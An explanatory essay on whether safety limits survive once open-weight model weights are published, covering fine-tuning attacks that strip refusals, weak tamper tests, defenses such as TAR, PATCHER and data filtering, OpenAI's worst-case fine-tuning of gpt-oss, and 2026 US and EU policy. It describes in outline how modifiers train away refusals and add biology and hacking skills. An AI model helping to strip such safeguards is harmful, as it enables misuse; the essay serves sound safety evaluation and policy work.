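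The worst-case score was above 0.74 for every model. It ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 among models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the weights) and no special defense. Harmless fine-tuning also had an effect, leaving Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average score of 0.35. The main comparison covers only small models. In a preliminary check on two larger ones, fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples took Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for its 8-billion-parameter relative, and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B to 0.86, compared with 0.81 for its smaller relative. The larger models were no harder to modify, but the check covered only two.

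When Hossain and colleagues removed the cap on lost ability, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B found one whose MMLU-Pro score had fallen from 59 percent to 18 percent. This model looks dangerous by its harmfulness score alone, but it would be of little practical use to anyone.

The measurement before modification matters too. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before tampering and 0.90 after, so most of the problem was already there when the developer released the model.

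StrongREJECT measures only whether a model helps with harmful requests of a general kind, so testing a public panel's rule requires its own questions. For the hypothetical rule on discriminatory hiring, a tester could write a few hundred requests like the manager's, phrased in different ways, and score the answers by whether the model met the panel's criteria of warning about the legal risks and not supplying the plan. Qi and colleagues took their categories from published policies, and their method would work well here because it ties the test to the text of the rule. The set should also include lawful requests for hiring advice, since a model that refuses to discuss hiring at all would otherwise get a perfect score.

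### How weak tests mislead

The most common fault in these tests is that the attack is too weak. Researchers designed many defenses with limited attacks in mind, so Hossain and colleagues also ran a weakened version of one attack, with at most 64 training steps (small adjustments of the weights) and only 2 percent harmful data. Under this attack, a defense called Booster, with carefully chosen settings, cut Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07. Under the full-strength attack, models protected by either of the two defenses examined this way scored at least 0.82, whatever the model or settings. By publishing only the weak-attack result, a developer could mislead readers about how well a defense resists stronger attacks without saying anything false.

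Results also depend on who does the testing. According to Casper and colleagues, researchers who propose a defense often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but when other people test these defenses, the best last only several hundred steps. In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper gave an even lower figure for safeguards that developers add after pre-training, "a few dozen, maybe a couple hundred at best". This gap can arise without dishonesty, because researchers tune a defense against the attacks they thought of, and outside testers try different ones.

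Multiple-choice tests can overstate how much dangerous knowledge a model has. O'Brien and colleagues used a public test of knowledge about biological threats, with four possible answers to each question, and found that always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, when blind guessing would score 25. A model could therefore seem to have kept dangerous knowledge, or to have relearned it, when it had only learned how people write multiple-choice questions. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test in which the model never sees the options side by side.

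Tests can also leave out modifications that people routinely make to models. Most research has looked at fine-tuning. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody has yet studied pruning (deleting parts of a model), merging or compression as deliberate attacks on models with tamper-resistant training. Yet compressed copies made up most of the uncensored repositories that 10a Labs counted.

Developers often publish no test of whether a model's limits survive modification. According to *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), public disclosures do not suggest that leading open-weight developers thoroughly test what their models can do once the safeguards are removed. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful purposes as a test before release. If a developer reports that its model refuses 99 percent of some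 class of requests, that figure applies only to the model as published, not to retrained copies.

### Training a model to resist tampering

One way to make a limit harder to remove is to simulate its removal during training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR, which simulates several steps of a modifier's attack and then adjusts the weights so that the attack would do less damage. Its developers tried it both for restricting knowledge useful for weapons and for preserving refusals. They reported that it was the first method to withstand the attacks they considered in either setting.

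Later evaluations of TAR were much less favorable. O'Brien and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it was resource-intensive and delicate to run, and they cite two earlier evaluations in which it struggled to resist fine-tuning and damaged the model's fluency and unrelated abilities. Hossain and colleagues tested the version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that TAR's developers published. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the ordinary model's, a modest improvement, but its MMLU-Pro score was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary model. Some of that drop came from failing to answer in the requested format, but the model also got more answers wrong. Its MMLU-Pro score was about 60 percent lower before anyone attacked it, six times the loss that the test allowed a modifier to cause.

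Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defenses, including TAR, and applied each to three models. On the two models that already had safety or instruction training, four of the defenses left average harmfulness after malicious tampering within 0.04 of the undefended figure. Two others cut the general ability of the Llama models from 0.38–0.46 to 0.07–0.09, and the models still became harmful. The rebuilt TAR helped slightly on one model and not at all on the other two.

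Work from 2026 tries to strengthen the rehearsal. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a method called PATCHER, which rests on the idea that earlier defenses practiced against attacks that were too short. Longer simulated attacks are costly if the developer has to run a new one for every small adjustment of the weights, so PATCHER runs one long attack and reuses the result many times. If θ stands for the model's weights and θ_att for the weights after a simulated attack, the damage is the difference between them:

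δ = θ_att − θ

The method then trains the model to give safe answers both as it is and with the damage added. It minimizes

L = α × L_safe(θ + δ) + (1 − α) × L_safe(θ)

where L_safe is lower the more readily the model gives safe answers, and α sets how much weight the damaged version gets. The team used α = 0.5. A value of 1, which ignores the undamaged model, sometimes left it producing incoherent text. In the main version, each simulated attack ran for 300 steps, its result served for 1,000 steps of defense, and the cycle repeated 15 times.

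The team tested the method on a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. After 2,000 steps of tampering, they counted how often it gave fully harmful answers to requests from the standard AdvBench set.

| Source of the harmful data used for tampering | Ordinary safety training | TAR | PATCHER |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection that supplied the simulated attacks | 56.0% | 91.2% | 18.2% |
| A second collection | 70.4% | 92.1% | 37.1% |
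| A third collection | 76.1% | 97.0% | 71.4% |

The first row is impressive, but a real modifier chooses the data. The third row shows what a modifier could get by picking a dataset the developer hadn't prepared for, and there the method hardly helped. The protection also weakened as the amount of tampering data grew. TAR did worse than no special defense, though a rival team got these results using its own setup on a small model. PATCHER's safety training took 2.25 times as long as ordinary safety training, or 1.55 times as long on more hardware. That seems practical, and the method may well be a step forward. But all the results come from the team that invented it, so it still needs an independent test that searches for the strongest attack, as TamperBench does.

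### Leaving the knowledge out

Another approach is to keep a model from learning something in the first place. O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text, after removing material related to biological threats. A keyword filter flagged documents that contained at least two terms from a blocklist, about 8 percent of the pre-training documents. In the strictest version, they deleted every flagged document. In another, a small classifier (a model trained to sort texts) rechecked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed to train a model.

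The filtered models scored about as well as an unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense, but did no better than chance on the harder version of the biology test. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 documents about the subject. Their scores stayed low through 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text made no difference to the filtered models, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, another technique, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. The filtered models were the most resistant in all but one of the comparisons.

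How much protection this gives depends on whether one counts only the attacker's computing or also the training material. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands more for little extra money. They argue that good training material may be the real obstacle. The biology collection and its tests cost over $200,000 to make, according to their developers, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble. If so, a hobbyist who could remove an ordinary refusal in an afternoon would need expert help to undo the effect of a filter, while a government laboratory would already have the experts. But nobody has established how much effort it takes to assemble a dangerous collection that works, and Casper and colleagues say it is still unclear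 whether any method can put up a meaningful barrier.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using knowledge that a user supplies. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked them with and without the relevant abstract. Filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using it, as intended. A modifier who fine-tuned the models and also supplied the abstract defeated every combination of defenses.

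This gap is serious because many systems now search the web for their users. But if a search tool can find the dangerous text, the user could have found it without a model, so the model adds less. Casper and colleagues also point out that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, so a model that knows nothing about a field may be worse at searching it. As far as they know, nobody has tested this on large models.

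The same gap can be useful for hosted services. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could run a filtered model and connect it to a database of sensitive knowledge only for trusted users. A panel that wanted only licensed researchers to have access to detailed virology could ask for this arrangement. The host would still have to check who is a researcher, but anyone else who got past the model's refusals would get little detailed virology from it.

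The evidence is still narrow. The models were weak for their size, handled only text and had no chatbot training, and the tests measured harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. The filters also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues add that it is uncertain whether filtering works across languages, for images, and in much larger models that learn more from less text. They also report that one attempt at filtering, in gpt-oss, was ineffective, which suggests that results depend on how the filtering is done. O'Brien and colleagues also trained models on false information about biological threats, but this gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone.

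A filter also protects only the model whose developer used it. The limit can hold on every copy of that model, including private ones, while many users still switch to unfiltered models.

### Limits on capability and limits on conduct

Filtering has worked much less well against bad behavior. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two research teams that removed toxic and other harmful text from training data and then gave their models the usual safety training. These models were sometimes easier to trick with clever prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien and colleagues tested some of these models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones.

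To explain this, they hypothesize that models learn technical knowledge and propensities differently. Technical knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of the training documents, so a model trained without those documents lacks it. A propensity, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, requires no precise knowledge, so a model can pick it up from almost any text about people or from a few later examples. Casper and colleagues similarly conclude from the wider literature that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can produce durable safeguards, but filtering for toxicity or refusals does not.

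The most important distinction for anyone choosing a public limit is between limits on capability and limits on conduct. A capability limit restricts what a model can do, and developers can sometimes make it last by keeping the relevant knowledge out of the model. A conduct limit restricts how a model uses abilities that it has for good reasons, and developers mostly cannot make it last once somebody has the weights. To tell which kind a proposed rule is, it helps to ask what someone would have to add to the model to break it. The rule limits capability if breaking it takes scarce expert knowledge, and conduct if a few dozen examples of a different attitude would be enough.

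The rule about discriminatory hiring is a limit on conduct. A model that can help the manager needs to know how to write a job advertisement and what employment law forbids. A personnel officer who wants to avoid discrimination needs a model that knows the same things, so no developer could reasonably remove that knowledge.

For some rules, it is less clear whether filtering the training data would work. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, as hacking is to defending computers. They also report that filtering out narrower scientific topics has not worked as well as filtering out whole fields. Developers could remove erotica from the training data, and they commonly block websites with a lot of adult material, but someone modifying the model could easily find more. A filter probably lasts only if the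 missing material is hard to replace.

Sorting the public's requests in the Anthropic experiment gives a discouraging result. The table covers the three things the public constitution stressed and two other wishes of the kind participants expressed. The researchers left the last of these wishes out of training.

| Principle | Kind of limit | What happens when someone modifies the model |
|---|---|---|
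| Give objective information | Conduct | A modifier can train in a slant, using facts the model already has |
| Be impartial | Conduct | The same, and political groups have a motive to do it |
| Be accessible to people with disabilities | Conduct | Few people would want to remove this, but training for other purposes could erode it |
| Never be racist | Conduct | A modifier can train the model to be racist, and filtering out toxic text has not reliably prevented this |
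| Report illegal activity | Neither, since it needs a means of reporting outside the weights | Whoever runs the copy can leave the reporting system out |

None of the five rules limits capability. A sixth rule, that no model may help anyone make a biological weapon, would do so, and filtering has the best results so far on this type of limit. But members of the public asked to write rules for a chatbot understandably think about how it should treat people, while filtering, the most durable technique, protects against specialist knowledge that few of them will ever ask about.

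Some of the limits on conduct in the table are more fragile in practice than others because people have more reason to break them. A political campaign has a reason to train away impartiality, but hardly anyone has a reason to make a model worse at helping blind users. The main danger to accessibility is therefore accidental damage during fine-tuning for another purpose. Testing accessibility after each round of training would catch most of this damage, and a business that found it would probably want to repair it.

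## Deciding whether the weights are published at all

Until a developer publishes a model's weights, every copy is on computers that the developer runs or rents, unless someone has stolen one. Publishing puts copies on other people's computers, where the developer cannot control them. OpenAI acknowledged in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that after releasing these two open-weight models, it would have no way to add safeguards or "to revoke access".

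A developer that holds a model back can still publish it later, after more tests or after somebody invents a better way to make safeguards last, but it can't take back weights it has already published. Researchers and businesses go without the model while the developer waits, but if waiting proves to be a mistake, the developer can correct it by publishing.

Withholding a model's weights matters most for limits on capability, and only while no published model has the capability in question. Keeping one more model private would do almost nothing to enforce the panel's rule on discriminatory hiring, because many downloadable models can already disguise a job advertisement.

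### The decision in steps

1. Estimate the worst that a capable modifier could make of the model. The estimate should state the modifier's skill, budget and data, as any test of tamper resistance should.
2. Compare the result with what people can already get. The danger that a release adds to what is already available is its marginal risk.
3. Set a threshold, meaning the level of ability at which the weights stay private. The developer should write it down before it sees the test results, because a company that has paid to train a model has a motive to draw the line just above the model's score.
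4. Decide, and name the people who decided.
5. Record the reasons, including the test results, the threshold and any advice that the developer rejected.

For steps 1 and 2, let *W(M)* be the highest score on a test of dangerous ability that any modification of model *M* reaches within the budget, and let *A* be the highest score among the tools already available. Then

marginal risk ≈ W(M) − A

The sign is only approximate because a test score measures danger only indirectly. For example, doubling a model's score on a virology quiz doesn't necessarily double the chance of an epidemic.

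### What OpenAI did with gpt-oss

OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on August 5, 2025. The larger model has about 117 billion parameters and fits on a single high-end graphics processor. The smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory. Before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI, with access to the company's best training tools, tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025).

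They imagined a modifier with technical skill, strong training infrastructure, the means to collect specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the resources to build such a model from scratch. They first trained the model not to refuse, by rewarding answers that complied with unsafe requests. This method, reinforcement learning, has a model practice a task and rewards its better attempts. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability.

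Next, the researchers tried to give the model dangerous skills. For biology, they trained it to search the web while it reasoned, and trained it on public and private biology datasets. In early experiments, it was weakest at debugging laboratory protocols, the step-by-step instructions for experiments. So they had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into protocols from the internet, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text.

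o3 also served as the yardstick. OpenAI had rated it below "High", a level in the company's own risk framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help toward creating known biological threats. If the worst version of gpt-oss was no better than o3, it was presumably below High as well. Wallace and colleagues also compared it with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

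| Biology test | Modified gpt-oss against o3 | Modified gpt-oss against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge (what specialists know but rarely write down) | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (errors in published protocols) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers on the stages of making a biological threat) | Worse | Within the margin of error of all three |
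| TroubleshootingBench (errors in unpublished protocols) | Worse | Clearly better |
| Four tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | About equal on average | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access |

On the Gryphon test, the released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version beat the human experts' score of about 20 percent.

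The attempt to make the model better at hacking mostly failed. The modified model scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and no model succeeded in the simulated computer networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals didn't help. The model also tended to mismanage its time and give up on promising approaches, and more hacking practice didn't fix this. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75 percent of them. An attacker might accept making that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but they would be conspicuous on somebody's live system.

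OpenAI had filtered hazardous biosecurity text out of gpt-oss's training data and cut several biology datasets by about half. Even so, gpt-oss did as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable model whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. Casper and colleagues reported this filtering as ineffective.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a little biological risk but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do, and this finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights. They didn't fine-tune the Chinese models, so they probably underestimated how dangerous those could already be made and overstated the marginal risk of gpt-oss. But they also used small training sets and simple tools, and they didn't try restoring the biology text that had been filtered out of the training data, so someone with more money or time might make gpt-oss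 more dangerous than they did. Their claim about marginal risk is therefore better supported than the claim that gpt-oss is below High, which has little room for error in biology if the modified model is about as good as o3.

### What outsiders could check

METR, a research organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, was one of three outside reviewers of the method. It considered o3 close to the High threshold because o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA. METR therefore pressed OpenAI about that test. An earlier version of the test had overestimated performance, and OpenAI corrected it and reran every model.

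METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. It judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six, including the correction to ProtocolQA and the invented protocol errors in the training data. In the sixth, METR asked for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process", and later said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry. It didn't disclose the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. METR suggested that developers could at least show concrete thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before each evaluation.

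So outsiders can check much of OpenAI's work on the first two steps, but they have to trust OpenAI on the threshold. METR also did its review under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post. At OpenAI's request, METR deleted a reference to a confidential draft, and it says its conclusions didn't change. OpenAI restricted the review to recommendations it could carry out within 14 business days. METR was not asked to consider a modifier with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for legitimate work and then publishes the result for others to build on.

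METR did not evaluate whether OpenAI should release the weights. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the modified model was below the High threshold.

### Why a rule based on marginal risk loosens

OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1. Partway through the testing, other developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI added them to the comparison. Both were good enough at biology that gpt-oss no longer stood out, so the marginal risk of releasing it fell during the tests.

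Keeping a model private protects nobody if an equally dangerous one can already be downloaded, and it deprives everyone else of the benefits, so there is good reason to count marginal risk. Wallace and colleagues gave the comparison with available models more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases because OpenAI couldn't intervene after publication.

The trouble comes when developers apply the rule one after another. Suppose each publishes only if its model adds no more than a small amount, ε, to the best score already available. Each release can then raise that score by up to ε, and the next developer starts from the higher level. If the best score begins at A₀, the rule allows it to reach

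Aₙ ≤ A₀ + n × ε

after *n* releases. With invented numbers, if the best open-weight model scores 40, the danger line is 60 and ε is 3, seven releases could carry the score to 61 although every one of them passed the test. A developer that ignores the rule can take it there in one step, and the others may then follow without adding any marginal risk at all.

Wallace and colleagues saw the problem and advised developers to consider absolute risk as well, so that a series of small advances doesn't reach a dangerous level. The effect depends heavily on how a developer combines the two tests. If a model may be released when it passes *either* test, one reckless release above the danger line allows every other developer to match it. If it must pass *both*, careful developers have to hold back models that are no worse than those already available to download. That is a burden and can look pointless,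 but it avoids adding more copies, better tools and easier versions of the same danger.

OpenAI did not have to choose between the two tests, because it judged that gpt-oss passed both, but developers in late 2026 may have to. The House committees reported that a Chinese open-weight model now builds cyber exploits about as well as a model that Anthropic had held back. If that is right, a developer that considered only marginal risk could publish a similarly capable model and truthfully say that it added little danger.

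### The letter and the reply

In July 2026, some American officials were reportedly considering banning US companies from using Chinese open-weight models. The industry responded on July 24 with a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. NVIDIA's copy lists 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, and Microsoft's later copy lists more than 200. According to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend, although both sell mostly closed models, and Anthropic did not sign.

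The signatories concede the main fact against them, that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They argue that prohibition is the wrong response, for three main reasons.

- Defense. Attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses.
- Transparency. Many more people can examine an open-weight model, find its faults and develop safeguards, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.
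- Competition. Relying on a few closed models leaves critical technology with a few providers and creates single points of failure.

They also want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", and they ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

Hugging Face's experience supports the argument that open weights help defenders, since its staff had to use open-weight models to investigate the July break-in after closed ones blocked their work. Access to weights also let Hossain and colleagues test 21 models for tamper resistance. However, a researcher who finds a fault in a published model can't fix anyone else's copy. Waiting for demonstrated harm suits a product that its maker can recall, but a developer can't recall published weights after learning that the model helped someone make a weapon.

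The signatories' point about competition complicates the enforcement of public limits. Having only a few large providers is a worrying concentration of power, but getting four companies to adopt a rule is much easier than getting four hundred to do so.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied within days in a post on the company's site. He wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using open-weights models would not stop cyber or biological attacks, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed three other measures: keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, acting against industrial-scale distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one), and requiring safety testing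 of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release.

Amodei agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen some kinds of competition and give customers more control, but he disputed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. In biology, he argued, a capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a virus from widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defense would take years. The signatories pointed to cybersecurity, where a defender with the same model may be able to fix a flaw the day it is found. Both could be right about their own example, which suggests that the answer should differ by field.

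He wants testing before release to settle such questions. A test like OpenAI's can measure what a modified model can do, but not whether attackers or defenders would benefit more, so someone would still have to judge that. He also doesn't say in his post what should happen when an open-weight model fails. The developer of a closed model that failed could add filters and monitoring. The developer of an open-weight model could only change the weights or keep them private, and if a mandatory test leads to the weights staying private, it amounts to a ban on releasing that model openly. I suspect the two sides mainly disagree about this, since neither proposes to ban all open-weight models and the signatories object to premature restrictions.

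Both sides also have money at stake, since Anthropic sells closed models and many of the signatories sell chips, cloud computing or services built on open weights. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) accuses the company of opposing a ban while attacking what makes open-weight models good. He regards distillation as a form of learning rather than theft, and he warns that restrictions would push developers to build on foreign tools. Amodei's measures on chips and distillation would make Chinese open-weight models weaker, and he says openly that their purpose is to slow Chinese development.

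### Who may decide

None of the collective processes described so far was designed to decide whether a developer should publish its weights, though one of OpenAI's grant teams may have raised the subject in one of its questions. OpenAI released gpt-oss in the same month that it published the results of its 2025 survey, which covered only how a model should answer prompts.

American voters had a say on AI in November 2026, mostly about data centers. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. A county can block a data center by refusing a building permit, but it has no comparable power over the publication of model weights.

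For now, the developer decides whether to publish a model's weights. An executive order of June 2, 2026 provides for a framework for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. A developer can therefore publish the weights without going through the review.

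In September, three senators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, were negotiating a bill that would change this. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the bill would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, and would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, subject to challenge in federal court. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), the commerce secretary could also demand proof of reasonable precautions and send government auditors to test the products. The negotiators hadn't published a text by mid-September, so it is unclear how the bill would treat open weights.

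Anthropic objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to seek injunctions and pushed for mandatory public disclosure of risks instead, according to Punchbowl reporting relayed in Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to proposing a bill*. This matters for Amodei's proposal, because a testing requirement does little if nobody can act on a bad result. By September 29 the Senate talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026), and Cruz said that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election. President Trump had already suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI.

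The House has proposals of its own, which differ in how early the government would step in.

- The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have large developers disclose their risk assessments before each release and submit to independent audits every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that these duties would apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small laboratory could publish weights without meeting them.
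- The American AI Security Act, which Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on November 10, would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a model before release. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill is with two House committees.
- The Ban Superintelligence Act would act earlier still, by requiring a federal permit to work on "advanced" AI. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reports that a new department would define the term and could adjust it over time. It is unclear whether moderate Democrats will support it.

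The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) puts at 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted in favor, it would need about 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives. The roundup also reports that Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Obernolte and may go ahead without him. Bills that haven't passed by January lapse with the old Congress, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

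### What a national decision can't reach

American law can stop an American company from publishing, but the leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese. The table shows what each kind of measure could do in the two cases.

| Measure | American model, not yet published | Chinese model, already published |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release, or a power to block it | Can delay or stop publication | No effect |
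| Order to shut a model down | Can stop the developer from running it | Might stop American hosts, but not private copies |
| Ban on government use of Chinese models | No effect | Keeps the model off government devices |
| Limits on chip sales to China | No effect | No effect on this model, but may slow its successors |

*House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes a July bill in Congress that would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on October 1, would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026). Neither of these last two bills would stop a private citizen from downloading a Chinese model.

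Export controls can apply directly to a model, as the June order against Anthropic did. A similar order against an unpublished open-weight model would in practice forbid its publication, because a public download can't exclude foreigners. Controls on chips affect models indirectly. After the election, lawmakers circulated language for the annual defense bill that would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. The leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the bill. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips in overseas data centers. Chip controls might weaken or delay the next Chinese model, but its developer would still decide whether to publish it.

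The value of blocking an American release therefore depends on how far the model is ahead of the best one that foreign developers have published or soon will. If it is well ahead, blocking it delays public access to its capabilities, perhaps by about half a year at the current gap between open and closed models, and defenders can use that time to prepare. If it is only level with a Chinese model, as gpt-oss roughly was in biology, blocking it would achieve very little and would remove an American alternative from the market, which the July signatories fear.

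Amodei accepts that testing would work only if it were global, which would require the Chinese government to agree. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because an epidemic would threaten China too. That reasoning is plausible for pandemics but would be hard to extend to a rule about how chatbots treat job applicants.

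## Rules that apply after release: licences, modifiers, hosts and users

Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can take them back, but the people who use them are still subject to contracts and laws. The main rules apply to four groups.

| Who must comply | Example | What somebody has to notice | Who enforces it | How people get around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone who accepts a license | The prohibited uses of Meta's Llama 3.2 | A forbidden use, often on a private computer | The developer, by suing | Choosing a model with a looser license, or keeping quiet |
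| Modifiers | The EU AI Act's duties for providers | Who changed the model, and how much computing it took | The European Commission's AI Office | Staying under the computing threshold, or publishing anonymously |
| Hosts and model-sharing sites | Hugging Face's content rules | A forbidden model or tool among a great many others | The site, sometimes under pressure from regulators or payment firms | Uploading it again under another name or elsewhere |
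| Users | The US Take It Down Act | A published image, and who published it | Prosecutors and, for platforms, the Federal Trade Commission | Hiding one's identity, or never publishing the image |

### What a license can forbid

OpenAI published gpt-oss under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive license. Anyone may use the model, change it and pass it on, even for profit, as long as they keep the license and copyright notices. OpenAI added only a short usage policy that requires users to obey the law. Someone can train away the model's refusals and publish the result without breaking any of these terms.

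Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compared the license for Meta's Llama 3.2 with the Open Source Definition, the software industry's conditions for calling a license open source. Llama's license allows people to redistribute the model and versions derived from it. But companies with more than 700 million monthly users need Meta's permission, and nobody may use the model for any purpose on a list of prohibited uses. Both restrictions fail the definition, which doesn't let a license discriminate between users or purposes. A developer that wrote a publicly set limit into its license would therefore have to stop calling the model open source under that definition.

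Meta's list of prohibited uses for Llama includes employment discrimination, so the license already more or less contains the hypothetical panel's rule about hiring. A manager who runs Llama on their own computer and asks it how to avoid hiring women without being sued has broken the terms. Meta has no way to find out, because the conversation never leaves that computer.

Public breaches don't seem to have many consequences either. Nobel and colleagues think that badLlama, a version of Llama with all the original safeguards removed, plausibly violates Meta's licence. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it. It concludes that such terms are often hard to enforce, and that access to the weights matters more than the legal restrictions on them.

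There is no well-known court case in which a developer has enforced a ban on certain uses of its model. Courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licenses, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a US appeals court held that violating those conditions can be copyright infringement. It is uncertain whether this helps model developers. Model weights come from a training process rather than being written by a person, so it is unsettled whether anyone holds copyright in them. If nobody does, the license is only a contract, and someone who got a copy from a third party may never have agreed to it.

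Licenses probably work best on businesses that have lawyers and a reputation to lose. A developer that wanted a public bound to hold on other companies' services could require in its license that anyone hosting the model for paying customers apply the bound. Hosts are far fewer than private users, and a tester can check a host's behavior by sending it requests. But a host that disliked the condition could instead offer another model, such as DeepSeek R1 or Alibaba's Qwen3, which both have permissive licenses.

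### When a modifier takes on a developer's duties

The EU's AI Act puts most of its duties on providers. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider is anyone who develops an AI system or a general-purpose model and places it on the market under their own name, "whether for payment or free of charge". A developer who releases a model's weights for free under their own name is therefore still a provider.

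The European Commission published guidelines in July 2025 on which models count as general-purpose. As EUbusiness summarizes them, a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations) and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Since August 2025, the Act has required providers of such models to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

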